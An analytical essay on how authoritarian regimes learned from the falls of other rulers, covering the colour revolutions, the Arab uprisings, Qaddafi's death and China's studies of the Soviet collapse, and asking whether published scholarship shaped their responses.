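Hall finds that security councils, interior ministries and security services do much of the learning, helped by joint exercises that regional organisations run. Diplomats also take part. During protests in Moldova in 2015–16, the Ukrainian ambassador met Interior Ministry staff to discuss the Euromaidan. Ukraine by then had an elected government that owed its position to the Euromaidan, so elected governments hold such conversations too.

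These exchanges explain the joke that 90 per cent of what to do "can be found on Google". Hall compares the rest to swimming, which people can read about online but which feels very different in the pool. An official who has cleared a square can presumably tell a colleague which part of the plan failed and what the crowd did next. Within Russia, regional officials compare notes on whether police tactics from Moscow would work in a smaller city such as Saransk. The Kremlin also found that rough treatment of protesters by regional police led to more protests in Moscow, which it would not have learned from a manual on crowd control. The Interior Ministry changed its tactics in Moscow and St Petersburg for fear of setting off a spiral.

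The joke is weak evidence, but if it is even roughly right, it should only partly reassure someone deciding whether to publish. One more paper adds little when most of the material is already public. But the joke also implies that officials look things up, and that they could get most of a method from a public source and help with the rest from colleagues abroad.

Hall concludes that regimes are as likely to learn from examples at home as from foreign ones. The change in Minsk after 2006 supports this. So does the case of Petro Poroshenko, who became president of Ukraine after the Euromaidan and drew lessons from Yanukovych's mistakes. But regimes can forget even dramatic failures at home. Russians protested over cash benefits in 2005, yet Hall finds that the government failed to learn from this when it introduced a new pension policy in 2018, which led to protests again.

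### Yanukovych's wrong lesson

Yanukovych had one of the strongest reasons to learn from the Orange Revolution, since it had denied him the presidency. Hall (2017), in *Learning from past experience*, lists his responses. He improved his image and built up his Party of Regions as an electoral force. Once in office, he coerced the opposition, expanded the security forces and pro-regime groups, and concentrated power in a close circle known as the "family". Most of these steps corrected a weakness he had seen in 2004, but concentrating power lost him the support of the rival clans, which he needed in 2014.

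Yanukovych also borrowed from abroad. During the Euromaidan, his government passed restrictions known as the "dictatorship laws", which Hall traces to earlier Belarusian and Russian legislation. A single leader dominated politics in Belarus and Russia, but Ukraine still had several competing networks of politicians and businessmen, and the laws made the protesters angrier.

The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since many people had expected Yanukovych to survive, as the title of Way (2014) indicates: *Why Ukraine’s Yanukovych Fell… Though Many Predicted He Wouldn’t*. Matsiyevsky (2018) points out that he withstood the pressure for three months, unlike Kuchma in 2004, and his tighter control of the state may have helped him last that long. Elites may also have abandoned him because dozens of protesters were shot in February 2014, whatever they thought of the previous four years. Hall's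 explanation is still plausible, because politicians with no stake in a government have little reason to stand by it when it starts killing people.

### Did the analysts read scholarship?

In Belarus, and less clearly in Russia, security officials set their priorities in response to a revolution in neighboring Ukraine. They then worked out what to do through staff analysis, conversations with colleagues and their own failures. The reassuring argument is right about how they set their priorities, but scholarship could still have shaped what they did, depending on what the analysts were reading.

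Nothing known about the KDB's 2005 dossier suggests that it drew on scholarship. Hall mentions only information from the embassy. More recent Belarusian analysis refers to published work. Grodno Region's *Modern Technologies for Destabilising Society* (2021) is a briefing with slides by the Belarusian Institute of Strategic Research, and much of it deals with the mass protests after the 2020 presidential election. It attributes some of the protesters' tactics to the "templates" of Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued methods of non-violent action, and others to Hong Kong, Armenia and the Baltic states. It describes the first days after the vote as an attempt at a "Ukrainian scenario", in which huge crowds would seize government buildings.

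Parts of the briefing are propaganda, but it openly describes the regime's mistakes. The crackdown turned a protest about the election result into a protest about violence, and state television could not reach people who got their news from Telegram and YouTube. The briefing recommends systematic monitoring of online media, in which "smart" systems would play the decisive part.

Scholarship has a small role here. The regime could have drawn the recommendations from its own trouble in 2020 and from watching Hong Kong, while Sharp's work provides labels for what the protesters did. The briefing does not name any of his works, so the institute may have known them second-hand. But Sharp wrote for people resisting dictatorships, and a dictatorship's analysts still found a use for his work. A researcher who publishes to help defenders of democracy cannot assume that only they will read the result.

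The Russian evidence shows how scholarship can reach a security ministry indirectly. Kazakov and Konovalov (2025), who wrote *Colour revolutions in former Soviet Union states* at an Interior Ministry law institute, count seven successful and seven failed colour revolutions. They derive a common sequence, from agitation through mass protest to a pro-Western elite taking power. Their 17 references are a presidential decree and 16 Russian-language publications. In one of these publications, Aleksandr Naumov of Moscow State University reviews foreign research on colour revolutions. Another is *The “Belarusian Syndrome” in the Context of the Updated Roadmap of Colour Revolutions* by Gribin and Pletnev, a professor at the Foreign Ministry's university and a retired colonel who advises a military academy.

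So an English-language paper could influence an interior ministry even if no minister read it, because a Russian academic might summarise it for colleagues who train the police. The summary would probably leave out detail, which offers some protection if the danger is a precise method but very little if it is the basic idea.

Kazakov and Konovalov offer little practical help to a police commander, since they blame successful revolutions on Western plotting and attribute some recent failures to Russia's support for its allies. Naumov's *To the Question of Reasons for the Failure of Color Revolutions* (2024) is more useful, because it examines why the Minsk protest of 2006 failed and how the state countered it. These works all appeared after Russia had founded Nashi, passed the foreign agents law and created the National Guard, so they cannot have influenced those decisions. They are better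 evidence that people who teach Russian police officers now read and write academic articles on how revolutions fail.

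## Tracing lessons from the falls of Mubarak, Qaddafi and later rulers

Hosni Mubarak resigned as president of Egypt on 11 February 2011, four weeks after Tunisia's ruler, Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, had fled abroad. Mubarak's fall alarmed governments from Morocco to China. Bank and Edel found that Algeria, Bahrain, Jordan and Syria responded very differently in their use of repression, payments to citizens and legal reform. Some of the difference reflects what each government could afford, but it also suggests that they did not all draw the same lesson from events in Cairo, although they had watched much the same footage.

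### Money and troops in the Gulf

Within days of Mubarak's resignation, Saudi Arabia announced $10.7 billion in pay rises, new jobs and loan forgiveness. Knowledge at Wharton's *To Stave Off Arab Spring Revolts, Saudi Arabia and Fellow Gulf Countries* puts the total at $37 billion by the end of February and reports another $93 billion in March. For comparison, the kingdom's whole foreign aid budget in 2009 was $3.1 billion. Qatar later announced $8 billion in higher pay and benefits for state and military staff, and Abu Dhabi planned nearly $2 billion in housing loans. Merrill Lynch estimated that social spending across the region had totaled $150 billion since the unrest began.

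The timing strongly suggests a link to Cairo. King Abdullah had just returned from three months of medical treatment and might have been generous anyway, but that does not explain why the sums kept growing as protest spread to Bahrain and Libya. He also used the March speech to warn against attempts to undermine the kingdom and to praise the security forces for preventing planned protests, according to The Express Tribune's *Saudi king orders $100 billion in social benefits* (2011).

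MEED's *Riyadh spends to curb unrest* counted 41 royal decrees and concluded that the Saudi leadership trusted money rather than political reform to prevent protest. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Autocrats* describes an old bargain across the region, in which governments bought peace with public jobs, favours and subsidies. Mubarak's fall seems to have persuaded the Saudi government to quickly spend far more on a method it already used.

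In Bahrain, protesters imitated Tahrir Square by camping at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, Manama. In March the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies, authorised a military intervention, and Saudi troops entered Bahrain. Bahraini forces then cleared the camp and demolished the monument at its centre. The resemblance to Cairo may have made the government more anxious to remove the protesters, but a Sunni monarchy ruling a mostly Shia population with a long history of unrest already had reason to do so.

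Other rulers may have learned more from how foreigners reacted. Lynch points out that they could judge how much violence they could safely use by comparing the international responses to repression in Egypt, Bahrain and Libya. Bahrain, which hosts an American fleet, faced only criticism, while Libya faced air strikes.

The clearest case of one regime copying another's method is Jordan's constitutional reform of 2011. Thomas Richter and André Bank, in the POMEPS collection, describe how it closely followed Morocco's in both design and sequence of steps. Morocco's king had kept his throne and the reform appeared to have worked, so Jordan's monarchy was borrowing from an orderly success rather than learning from a fall, as the Latin American opposition leaders had done when they studied Spain's transition. Richter and Bank think that most regimes in 2011 were instead trying to avoid other rulers'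 mistakes, but a ruler who knows what Mubarak did wrong still has to work out what would have succeeded.

### China's precautions

Paal (2011) remarked in *China Reacts to Middle East Unrest* that China's leaders behaved as if the uprisings were next door. In February an anonymous appeal for a Chinese "Jasmine Revolution", named after Tunisia's, circulated online. Few people turned up, but police detained dozens of lawyers, writers and activists over the following weeks, and the artist Ai Weiwei in April. Search engines and microblogs reportedly blocked the Chinese words for "Egypt" and "Libya", according to *Authorities Censor Access to Information on Middle East and Chinese*, a report by the CECC, an American government commission on China.

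On 19 February, eight days after Mubarak resigned, President Hu Jintao told party leaders that they needed to manage online opinion better. The party had been developing the speech's theme, "social management", for years, so Mubarak's fall may have made the idea more urgent rather than inspired it. By the autumn, China had set up a new state internet office, and the Ministry of Public Security was urging police to use microblogs to "guide public opinion". The American think tank CNAS (2011) treated these steps as lessons from the Arab uprisings. But protests in Inner Mongolia in May had also given the government a domestic reason to tighten control, and it already ran the world's most sophisticated online censorship system.

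*Diffusion-Proofing* (Koesel and Bunce, 2013) compared how the Russian and Chinese leaderships responded to the colour revolutions and to the Arab uprisings. The two waves seemed to pose different threats, yet both governments took similar pre-emptive measures each time. This is somewhat at odds with Bank and Edel's finding that regimes learn mainly from neighbours and similar regimes, although a government can take precautions against a distant revolution without learning any technique from it. The similarity also makes it unclear how much Moscow and Beijing learned in 2011, since the Arab uprisings may only have prompted them to repeat measures they already knew.

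### The Syrian committee

The most explicit report of a regime studying Mubarak's fall comes from Syria. In February 2011, President Bashar al-Assad reportedly formed a special committee to examine whether protest could spread to Syria and how to respond. By that account, the committee concluded that the Tunisian and Egyptian regimes fell because they failed to crush the protests at the start. When the first major protest broke out in the southern city of Deraa on 18 March, security forces began shooting almost immediately.

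If this is true, it is a nearly complete example of authoritarian learning, with an event in a peer regime, an internal analysis, a stated conclusion and a matching policy. But the evidence is thin. *The Dynamics of the Uprising in Syria* (Abbas 2011) reported that news of the committee and its conclusion had leaked, but did not say who leaked it. *Syria and the Future of Authoritarianism* (Heydemann 2013) cites Abbas for the story, so it is not independent confirmation. The regime might also have leaked the conclusion on purpose to frighten potential protesters.

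The authorities' conduct in February does not settle the matter. When traders in a Damascus market protested over a policeman's treatment of a young man, the interior minister came to persuade them to stop. Security forces broke up several later gatherings by force, but held people for only hours or days. The committee may not have finished its work by then. According to CIJA's *Behind the Curtain* (2023), a long-standing security body at first oversaw the response after Deraa, and Assad ordered the creation of a Central Crisis Management Cell only on 27 March. The cell later told security forces in Deir al-Zour to use more torture. A government with a finished plan would presumably have had its chain of command ready, though a committee could have recommended force without working out how to organise it.

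In public, Assad and his officials gave quite different lessons. MERIP's *Asad's Lost Chances* recounts a January interview in which Assad said that other rulers had reformed too late and that Syria was stable. According to the Doha Institute's *The General and Specific*, the regime also claimed that its stand against Israel made it more popular than the governments in Tunis and Cairo. Assad may have believed this. Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that he mistook Syrians' silence for loyalty, when many were only pretending to support him. If so, Mubarak's fall frightened him too little, the opposite of what the availability heuristic would predict.

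The committee's supposed conclusion was also a doubtful reading of Tunisia and Egypt. Police in both countries had killed protesters, and both presidents fell when their generals would not save them. In Syria, early violence helped turn protest into an armed uprising, and by mid-2012 many observers expected the regime to collapse. Crisis Group's *Syria following the script* (30 March 2011) had argued that Assad's strongest asset was the time he had been given to study events elsewhere, and that he had just missed another chance to use it. But he stayed in power for more than 13 years after that, so a ruler looking for a model could have drawn a very different conclusion.

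The general claim that Syria's leaders were watching other regimes has better support. Heydemann and Leenders (2011), in *Authoritarian Learning and Authoritarian Resilience*, argue that rulers learned from each other during the uprisings just as protesters did, especially where protests started late, and that several came to see repression as their best option. According to Richter and Bank's summary, the pair's later work presents evidence that the Syrian regime closely studied Qaddafi's war against the Libyan rebels to avoid his mistakes. Officials were looking for practical detail in an ongoing conflict whose most dramatic moment had not yet happened.

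### What regimes did not learn

Heydemann doubts that the crisis made Arab rulers inventive. The survivors mostly did more of what had worked before. Syria's regime had long filled its senior ranks with officers from Assad's Alawite minority and used criminal gangs, the *shabiha*, as enforcers. During the war it relied on those officers and turned the gangs into a formal militia, the National Defense Forces. It learned newer skills from its allies. Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of militiamen went to Iran for combat training, and Iranian and Hezbollah advisers taught Syrian commanders crowd control and urban warfare.

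The Russian military reportedly urged Syria to dissolve the militia and use regular forces instead, but the regime kept it, even though Russia was an indispensable ally. Reinoud Leenders, in the POMEPS collection, suggests this was because Iran had more influence and had invested heavily in the militia. Officers in the security services who refused new orders might disappear, but Heydemann, in the same collection, finds that the regime had more trouble imposing a policy that depended on people outside the state. When the government restricted imports in 2011, businesses resisted and it soon withdrew the rules.

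Some apparent lessons from abroad had domestic sources. Lynch doubts that the Turkish officers who attempted a coup in 2016 got the idea from the Egyptian army's 2013 takeover, because Turkey had a long history of coups. Protest clearly spread in a wave in 2011, but Richter and Bank cite research by Maria Josua that found no systematic evidence that Middle Eastern regimes' responses spread the same way.

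Rulers were slowest to learn about the grievances that had brought people onto the streets. Marwan Muasher, a former Jordanian foreign minister quoted by Arab Center Washington DC, complains that they wasted their reprieve after 2011 and failed to make politics more inclusive or tackle corruption and unemployment. The United Nations' Arab Human Development Reports had been urging such reforms since 2002. The rulers' inaction is some evidence for the reassuring view that published analysis rarely influences autocrats, but it shows little about how they would treat research on keeping power, because these reforms would have reduced their power.

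### Qaddafi's death and Putin

On 20 October 2011, Libyan fighters captured Muammar Qaddafi after NATO aircraft attacked his convoy. Phone videos showed him bloodied but alive shortly before he died. No other ruler's fall in that period was more vivid, and many writers say it strongly affected Vladimir Putin, then Russia's prime minister.

Putin had already spoken about Libya in March, when he told workers at a ballistic missile factory that the United Nations resolution authorising force resembled "medieval calls for crusades". According to The Moscow Times' *Putin Rips ‘Medieval Crusade’ in Libya* (2011), he listed Belgrade, Afghanistan and Iraq as earlier cases and said that events in Libya had "confirmed" Russia's decision to strengthen its defences. The government already planned to spend nearly 20 trillion roubles ($700 billion) on its armed forces by 2020, so by his account Libya supported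 an existing policy.

Six days after Qaddafi's death, Putin said that it was impossible to watch the television pictures "without disgust". The Moscow Times' *Putin Disgusted by Gadhafi Death Images* adds that he made no political statement. The only lesson he drew in public was about journalism. A fuller report in Dawn says he criticised broadcasters for showing the footage and called NATO's part in the death "a separate subject".

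The lesson usually attributed to Putin comes from the Russian journalist Mikhail Zygar, quoted in Business Insider's *The US intervention in Libya was a key turning point for Putin*. In Zygar's account, Putin noticed that nobody had touched Qaddafi while he was a pariah, but that he was overthrown and killed once he had opened up to the West. This is Zygar's description of Putin's thinking, and it does not match anything Putin said in public that year. It is also false that nobody touched Qaddafi while he was a pariah, since American aircraft bombed his compound in 1986, but Putin could have believed it anyway.

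According to a popular but unverified story, Putin watched the video of Qaddafi's killing again and again. His public remarks establish only that he had seen the footage. Even if the story is true, it would show that the killing preoccupied him, but not what he did in response. Putin announced his return to the presidency on 24 September 2011, almost four weeks before Qaddafi died, so the death cannot have caused that decision, though the NATO intervention could have contributed to it.

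### Libya and the nuclear lesson

In December 2003, Qaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. Days after the air strikes on Libya began in March 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called the agreement a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. The same week, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Qaddafi had handed his nuclear equipment to the West, and invited his audience to compare Libya's position with Iran's.

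The North Korean statement is poor evidence that Libya changed the government's beliefs. North Korea had already tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009, so it did not need Libya's example to persuade it to build them. American officials had also held up Libya's disarmament as a model for Pyongyang, which gave the government a good reason to publicise Qaddafi's fall. Libya may have had a smaller effect, by leading North Korea to demand more in return for disarming or by weakening any officials who favoured it. But the government was still willing to negotiate smaller concessions, and in February 2012 it agreed to suspend nuclear tests and some uranium enrichment in exchange for American food aid, although the deal soon collapsed.

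Iran is a better test because it had not built a weapon and still had a choice to make. If Khamenei really thought that giving up nuclear equipment had doomed Qaddafi, Iran should have been reluctant to give up its own. Yet in 2015 it agreed to remove about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and give up most of its enriched uranium in return for sanctions relief. Iran kept the ability to enrich, and Libya's example may have helped set that limit on what Khamenei would concede, but Iran had been insisting on enrichment for years before Qaddafi fell.

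The lesson may be wrong. Libya was far from having a usable nuclear weapon in 2003 and might never have built one. Such a weapon might have kept NATO out in 2011, but it would not have prevented the uprising in Benghazi or stopped soldiers from deserting.

### One fall, several lessons

A ruler who followed the news through 2011 could have drawn several plausible lessons, each with an obvious problem.

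| Possible lesson | Who may have drawn it | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crush protests at the start | Syria, if the leak was genuine | Early killings can bring out bigger crowds or start a war |
| Pay people before they protest | Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Abu Dhabi | Few governments have that much oil money |
| Reform before the crowds grow | Morocco and Jordan | Concessions may encourage further demands |
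| Never give up a weapons programme | North Korea and Iran, by their public statements | It does little against an uprising at home |
| Keep the army loyal | Any ruler who noticed that Mubarak's generals abandoned him | The event does not show how to do it |

Some of these lessons conflict. A government that shoots the first protesters will find it hard to present itself as a reformer a month later. Even "keep the army loyal" could mean several things. *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (Kotkin, 2026) describes rulers who give security agencies overlapping responsibilities so that they compete with each other, and who keep their bodyguards outside the main security services. Assad's regime relied more on recruiting officers from one minority whose fate was tied to his. Dividing the security services makes a coup harder but may also make them worse at working together. Watching footage of Tahrir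 Square does not help a ruler choose between these methods.

Studying Mubarak more closely would not have shown other rulers why he fell. He and Ben Ali had both ruled for decades, tolerated corruption among their relatives, made late concessions and lost the support of their generals, and any of these could explain their falls. To find out which mattered, a ruler would have to check whether those who survived, such as the rulers of Morocco, Jordan and Algeria, had avoided the same mistakes. A security service could make that comparison privately, but political scientists also do so routinely and publish the results. The Arab evidence shows that the falls alone were a poor guide, but it does not show that rulers used such research in 2011.

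### Assad, Maduro and Orbán

Assad himself fell in December 2024, when his army refused to fight the rebels advancing on Damascus. In 2013 Heydemann had attributed the regime's survival partly to an almost entirely Alawite officer corps that stayed loyal when tens of thousands of ordinary soldiers deserted. A ruler could reasonably have taken Syria as a model in 2013 and as a warning after Assad fell.

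The first public reactions from Assad's allies are weak evidence of what they learned, because they had supported him for years and now had to explain why he had lost. Putin, who gave Assad asylum, denied that his fall was a defeat for Russia. Khamenei blamed an American and Israeli plot and said that Iranian intelligence had warned the Syrian government in advance. *Russians Too See Putin's Weaknesses* (Clemens 2025) quotes a blunter warning from Leonid Ivashov, a retired Russian general, that Russia's army might also refuse to fight and that the regime "could fall as suddenly as Assad's". But Ivashov had called for Putin's resignation in 2022, so his warning is not evidence of what the Kremlin concluded.

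In January 2026 the United States removed Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro. Governments with nuclear programmes could easily cite him alongside Qaddafi, and their statements would need the same test as North Korea's in 2011. If these governments made a policy change they had previously resisted, that would suggest they had learned something, but not if they only used his removal as a new argument for an existing policy.

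Viktor Orbán's defeat in Hungary's April 2026 election, after 16 years in power, is more relevant to leaders who still have to win votes. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), by Javier Corrales and Susan Stokes, shows that it was less unusual than many people thought. They count 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office without completing a transition to authoritarian rule. Six leaders lost re-election bids after turnout surged, and term limits forced out another six.

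These figures could help an aspiring autocrat as well as an opposition party. They show that high turnout and term limits are common dangers to rulers, which nobody could establish from Orbán's defeat alone. But leaders were trying to get rid of term limits long before anyone published this count. In 2007 Hugo Chávez, then Venezuela's president, lost a referendum on abolishing them. He apparently learned from that defeat, and won a second referendum in 2009 after offering to end the limits for all posts and campaigning hard to bring out supporters who had stayed at home the first time.

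## Testing the claim against China's studies of the Soviet collapse

The Chinese Communist Party's study of the Soviet collapse is the best evidence against the claim that rulers ignore analysis. It began with the fall of other communist rulers. On 25 December 1989 a firing squad shot Romania's ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his wife. *The Use of Lenin in Chinese Sovietology after 1989* (Li 2018) reports that four days later the Chinese party's new leader, Jiang Zemin, warned officials that hostile foreign forces were trying to push their own party to "the verge of death". In December 1991 the Soviet Union broke up. These events frightened Chinese leaders, as the reassuring argument would predict, but the leaders also commissioned research on them, and party bodies were still producing studies thirty years later.

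### From the collapse to the 2004 plenum

The Soviet collapse changed what Chinese scholars studied. Before 1991, Chinese specialists had never systematically studied how the Soviet Union governed its many nationalities, according to *Chinese Observations of Soviet Nationality Affairs in the Mao and Post-Mao Eras*. By 1994 they had published several books on the causes of the collapse. Zuo, a Soviet specialist at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, describes this work in *A Review of Chinese Scholarship on the Collapse of the Soviet Union*. In 1996 Jiang called for research into the deep-seated causes. Wang Daohan, a former mayor of Shanghai, responded with a series of meetings, and more than 40 historians attended the first, in November 1997. In 2001 the party's International Department, which handles relations with foreign parties, held a seminar that American experts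 attended.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a large state research institution, set up two research groups in 2000, one on the Soviet Communist Party and one on the Soviet Union. Waldron (2009), in *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure*, reports that the authorities later made the groups' subject a national research topic and brought in party bodies, including the one that disciplines officials.

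Much of what outsiders know about these studies comes from the American political scientist David Shambaugh, who published a book on them in 2008. At the book's launch, recorded in the Brookings Institution's *China's Communist Party* (2008), Shambaugh said he had assumed the party was studying the collapse but had not realised how extensively. The party was also studying Syria, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, Latin America and the social democracies of northern Europe. Around 2003 Shambaugh took Western Soviet specialists to Beijing, where they spent three days comparing explanations of the collapse with their Chinese counterparts. Foreign scholarship therefore reached the party's analysts partly because foreign scholars presented it in person.

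The Diplomat's *The CCP's Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union's Collapse* dates the main study to 1993–2004 and names Zeng Qinghong, a close ally of Jiang, as its political sponsor. The party presented its conclusions in September 2004 at a plenum, a full meeting of its Central Committee. Shambaugh treats the plenum's communiqué and a long interview Zeng gave just afterwards as the official verdict on why the other communist parties fell.

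### Shambaugh's catalogue of lessons

Shambaugh's book contains a table of the causes that Chinese analysts identified. He told the Brookings audience that it had more than 60 entries. The Diplomat counts 44, although its totals for the four groups add up to 52.

| Group | Lessons | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 17 | Too much power in too few hands; a party that dominated the state |
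| Social | 15 | An isolated society; dogmatic intellectuals; disillusioned young people |
| Economic | 14 | Stagnation; excessive central control; bias against capitalism |
| International | 6 | The arms race; domination of client states; Western "peaceful evolution" |

"Peaceful evolution" is the party's name for a supposed Western strategy of undermining communist states without war. Of the six international lessons, only those on peaceful evolution and containment blamed the West. The other four were about Moscow's own mistakes.

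Nobody could have compiled this list just by watching the Soviet Union collapse. But with 50 causes, it gives little guidance about which matter most, and almost any policy would address at least one of them.

Shambaugh links the studies to five groups of reforms. Chinese analysts thought the Soviet party had decayed from the bottom up, so the Chinese party tried to revive its 3.5 million local organisations. It recruited entrepreneurs and professionals and removed incompetent members. It required officials to train for three weeks a year, plus three months every three years, mostly in practical skills such as budgeting and auditing. Its discipline commission punished about 110,000 officials a year. The party also experimented with consultation and limited elections. The Diplomat adds that some townships held competitive elections in this period. *The Adaptability of the Chinese Communist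 Party* offers a simpler account, in which the party identified four threats from the events of 1989 and responded to each. For instance, it allowed more private business to counter economic stagnation and brought potential rivals into the party to counter political pluralism.

A policy can fit a lesson without having come from it. Shambaugh cites the retirement of elderly leaders as a lesson from the Soviet collapse, but China had begun retiring them in the early 1980s. Corruption was also an old problem. Reviewing Shambaugh's book in *David Shambaugh, China's Communist Party*, Cheng (2008) objects that Shambaugh analysed the views of six scholars at official think tanks without being able to trace their effect on the leadership, and without linking their publications to particular policies. Specific advice to officials would be easier to trace, as Samuel Huntington's was in Brazil in the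 1970s. For China, the research and the official conclusions are well documented, but the evidence that they caused the reforms is mostly that the reforms came later and resembled what they recommended.

### Did the research guide policy or justify it?

In a second article, *Chinese Debates Concerning the Causes for the Collapse of the Soviet Union* (2018), Jie Li finds that many authors in Chinese academic journals of the 1990s blamed Leonid Brezhnev, who presided over 18 years of growing stagnation, and Joseph Stalin, who had built the system, rather than Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. Li uses this to dispute the standard account, given by several Western authors including Shambaugh, that Chinese scholars mostly blamed Gorbachev. This criticism is a little unfair to Shambaugh, who said at Brookings that Western scholars concentrated on Gorbachev, while the Chinese traced the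 trouble back to Stalin.

Li's explanation of why these scholars turned to Brezhnev is stronger evidence against the idea that research guided the party. In early 1992 Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful politician, toured the south of the country to revive market reforms that party conservatives had resisted since the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Articles blaming Brezhnev for avoiding reform multiplied from that year. They supported Deng's position, and some scholars said so openly. The historian Chen Zhihua wrote at the start of a 1998 book on Brezhnev that Deng's 1992 speech was the book's theoretical framework.

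Li's article on Lenin describes the same pattern in foreign policy. After Tiananmen, official newspapers urged people to study Lenin. Scholars found that he had favoured trading with the West while keeping a dictatorship at home, which Deng already wanted to do. If this was typical, the scholars mainly supplied arguments for decisions politicians had already made, and their research was much less influential than its volume suggests.

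At least once, scholars tried to influence the leadership. In 1996, more than 20 CASS researchers published *Chatting with the Secretary General*, a book addressed to Jiang. They warned that a leader who avoided reform for the sake of stability, as Brezhnev had, would end up with neither reform nor stability. Li reads the book as an admonition, although another scholar had taken it as praise. That same year, Jiang called for research into the deeper causes of the Soviet collapse, but no known evidence connects his request to the book.

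Li could not interview any of these people. CASS rejected his application to do research there, and he worked from published material in Hong Kong. Relying on publications probably makes the scholars look more obedient than they were, because an author who disagreed with Deng had good reason to keep the disagreement out of a journal and may have been franker in internal reports.

### How the lesson changed

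Zuo divides Chinese writers on the collapse into two schools. Historians of the Soviet Union, who work mainly from Russian sources, blame its institutions: power concentrated in one person, a privileged bureaucracy, and an economy that served heavy industry and the military better than consumers. Marxist theorists blame leaders who abandoned the party's ideology, above all Gorbachev. The historians' explanation implies that a communist party must reform its institutions to survive, while the theorists' explanation implies that it must enforce its ideology.

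In Zuo's account, the turning point came between about 2011 and 2013. Historians were making good use of newly opened Soviet archives, and in 2013 they published the first five volumes of a nine-volume history. The historian Han Kedi used detailed records to argue that the collapse had mainly internal causes and that American policy could not explain it. But the theorists had more influence outside the universities. The historians' research has slowed since 2014, and the last four volumes were still unfinished when Zuo wrote the review. Zuo belongs to the historians' school and may overrate its work, but the claim that the theorists gained influence fits what the party did next.

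According to The Diplomat, a new official study in 2011, twenty years after the collapse, attributed it to Gorbachev's pursuit of democracy, his rapid privatisation, his decision to end the Soviet party's control of ideology, and Western support for a "fifth column" inside the country. In a speech in January 2013, two months after becoming party leader, Xi Jinping narrowed the explanation further by blaming "historical nihilism", the Chinese party's term for accounts of history that discredit the party and its heroes. He argued that Soviet citizens had been taught to reject Lenin and Stalin, and that the Soviet party's organisations had then stopped functioning.

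Many of the policies that followed closely match this explanation. In 2013 a Central Committee document listed historical nihilism among the ideological threats to the party. China Brief's *Battling Nihilism* (2025) reports that China made slandering revolutionary heroes punishable in 2018 and a crime in 2021. Also in 2021, the authorities opened a hotline for reporting offenders, and online platforms removed more than two million posts. In 2022 the party declared the problem under control, and its theorists turned to "cultural nihilism", which they considered even more dangerous.

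In Dimitrov, Perry and colleagues' *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union's Collapse*, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov argues that the shift towards ideology reflects domestic political priorities rather than new findings. Chinese scholars of the 1990s studied economic performance, ethnic conflict and military spending, and compared the Soviet collapse with the fall of communist regimes in Eastern Europe and Mongolia. They also studied why communist parties stayed in power in countries such as Vietnam and Cuba. Much of that work has since stopped or declined. The Diplomat attributes leaders' growing worry about control to rising protest in China, the global financial crisis, the colour revolutions and the Arab uprisings. If that is right, later uprisings against other rulers helped determine which explanation of the Soviet collapse the party preferred, which gives the reassuring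 argument some support.

In January 2021 Xi instead emphasised that the Soviet party had cut itself off from the people and become a privileged bureaucratic group that protected its own interests. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics who contributed to the same collection as Dimitrov, connects this to Xi's "common prosperity" programme, which aimed to reduce inequality. But the explanation was not new. In 2006 CASS had devoted one part of an eight-part film for party members to the Soviet "privileged classes", and historians had written books on the subject. Sine points out in *Learning from the Soviet Collapse* that another film, which CASS researchers helped to make in 2022, left out privilege altogether. The party had several explanations available, and different parts of it were using different ones at the same time.

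Sine also warns against overstating how orderly the change was. The 2006 film already defended Stalin and blamed Gorbachev and Western infiltration, only two years after the plenum that supposedly concluded the causes were systemic. The film quotes Hu Jintao, Jiang's successor, complaining in 2000 that an earlier Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had thrown away "Stalin's knife". Leaders may have favoured the ideological explanation all along and changed only what they told lower officials. Li Shenming, the main author of both films, has said that blaming Gorbachev rather than the system was "consistent with the leadership's" view. His remark doesn't show whether he persuaded the leaders or followed them.

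The party also abandoned some of the earlier conclusions. According to China Digital Times, Shambaugh later lost faith in the party's ability to adapt and said he would applaud a return to the kind of political reform Zeng had sponsored.

So the party used analysis but chose from it according to what its leaders wanted. This offers only limited reassurance to a researcher deciding whether to publish. Such leaders will ignore most of what scholars write, including most advice to share power. But they are likely to use whatever seems to help them stay in office, and research on AI-enabled entrenchment could include ideas that do.

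### From a Chicago philosopher to party doctrine

Elizabeth Perry, a political scientist at Harvard, suggests that the party's concern with historical nihilism was partly influenced by *The Closing of the American Mind*, a 1987 American bestseller by the philosopher Allan Bloom. Bloom argued that American universities had stopped believing in the principles on which the country's democracy rested, and he called the second part of the book "Nihilism, American Style".

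Wang Huning, then a political scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, went to the United States in 1988 as a visiting scholar. *The Emperor's Tutor* (DeFalco, 2023) reports that he visited more than 30 cities and 20 universities. His account of the trip, *America Against America* (1991), cites Bloom and concludes that nihilism was weakening the whole American political system. Wang later joined the party's central policy research office and became the party's leading ideologist under Xi.

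| Link | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang read Bloom | Wang's book cites Bloom and discusses nihilism | Documented |
| Wang worked for the party's leaders | His posts under Jiang and Xi | Documented, though his influence is disputed |
| Wang's idea of historical nihilism came from Bloom | A shared word and a similar argument | Inferred |
| Wang introduced Xi to the idea | Perry calls this "a good bet" | Inferred |
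| Xi blamed historical nihilism for the Soviet collapse | His speech of January 2013 | Documented |

The dates count against the simplest version of this story. Perry herself notes that Jiang used the term "historical nihilism" in a speech in December 1989, about both the Tiananmen protests and the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Wang's book came out in 1991, so Jiang cannot have got the term from it. Jiang had run the party in Shanghai until the summer of 1989 and could have heard about Bloom from Wang in person, but that is speculation. By 2012 the party had used the term for more than twenty years, and Xi could have picked it up from many people.

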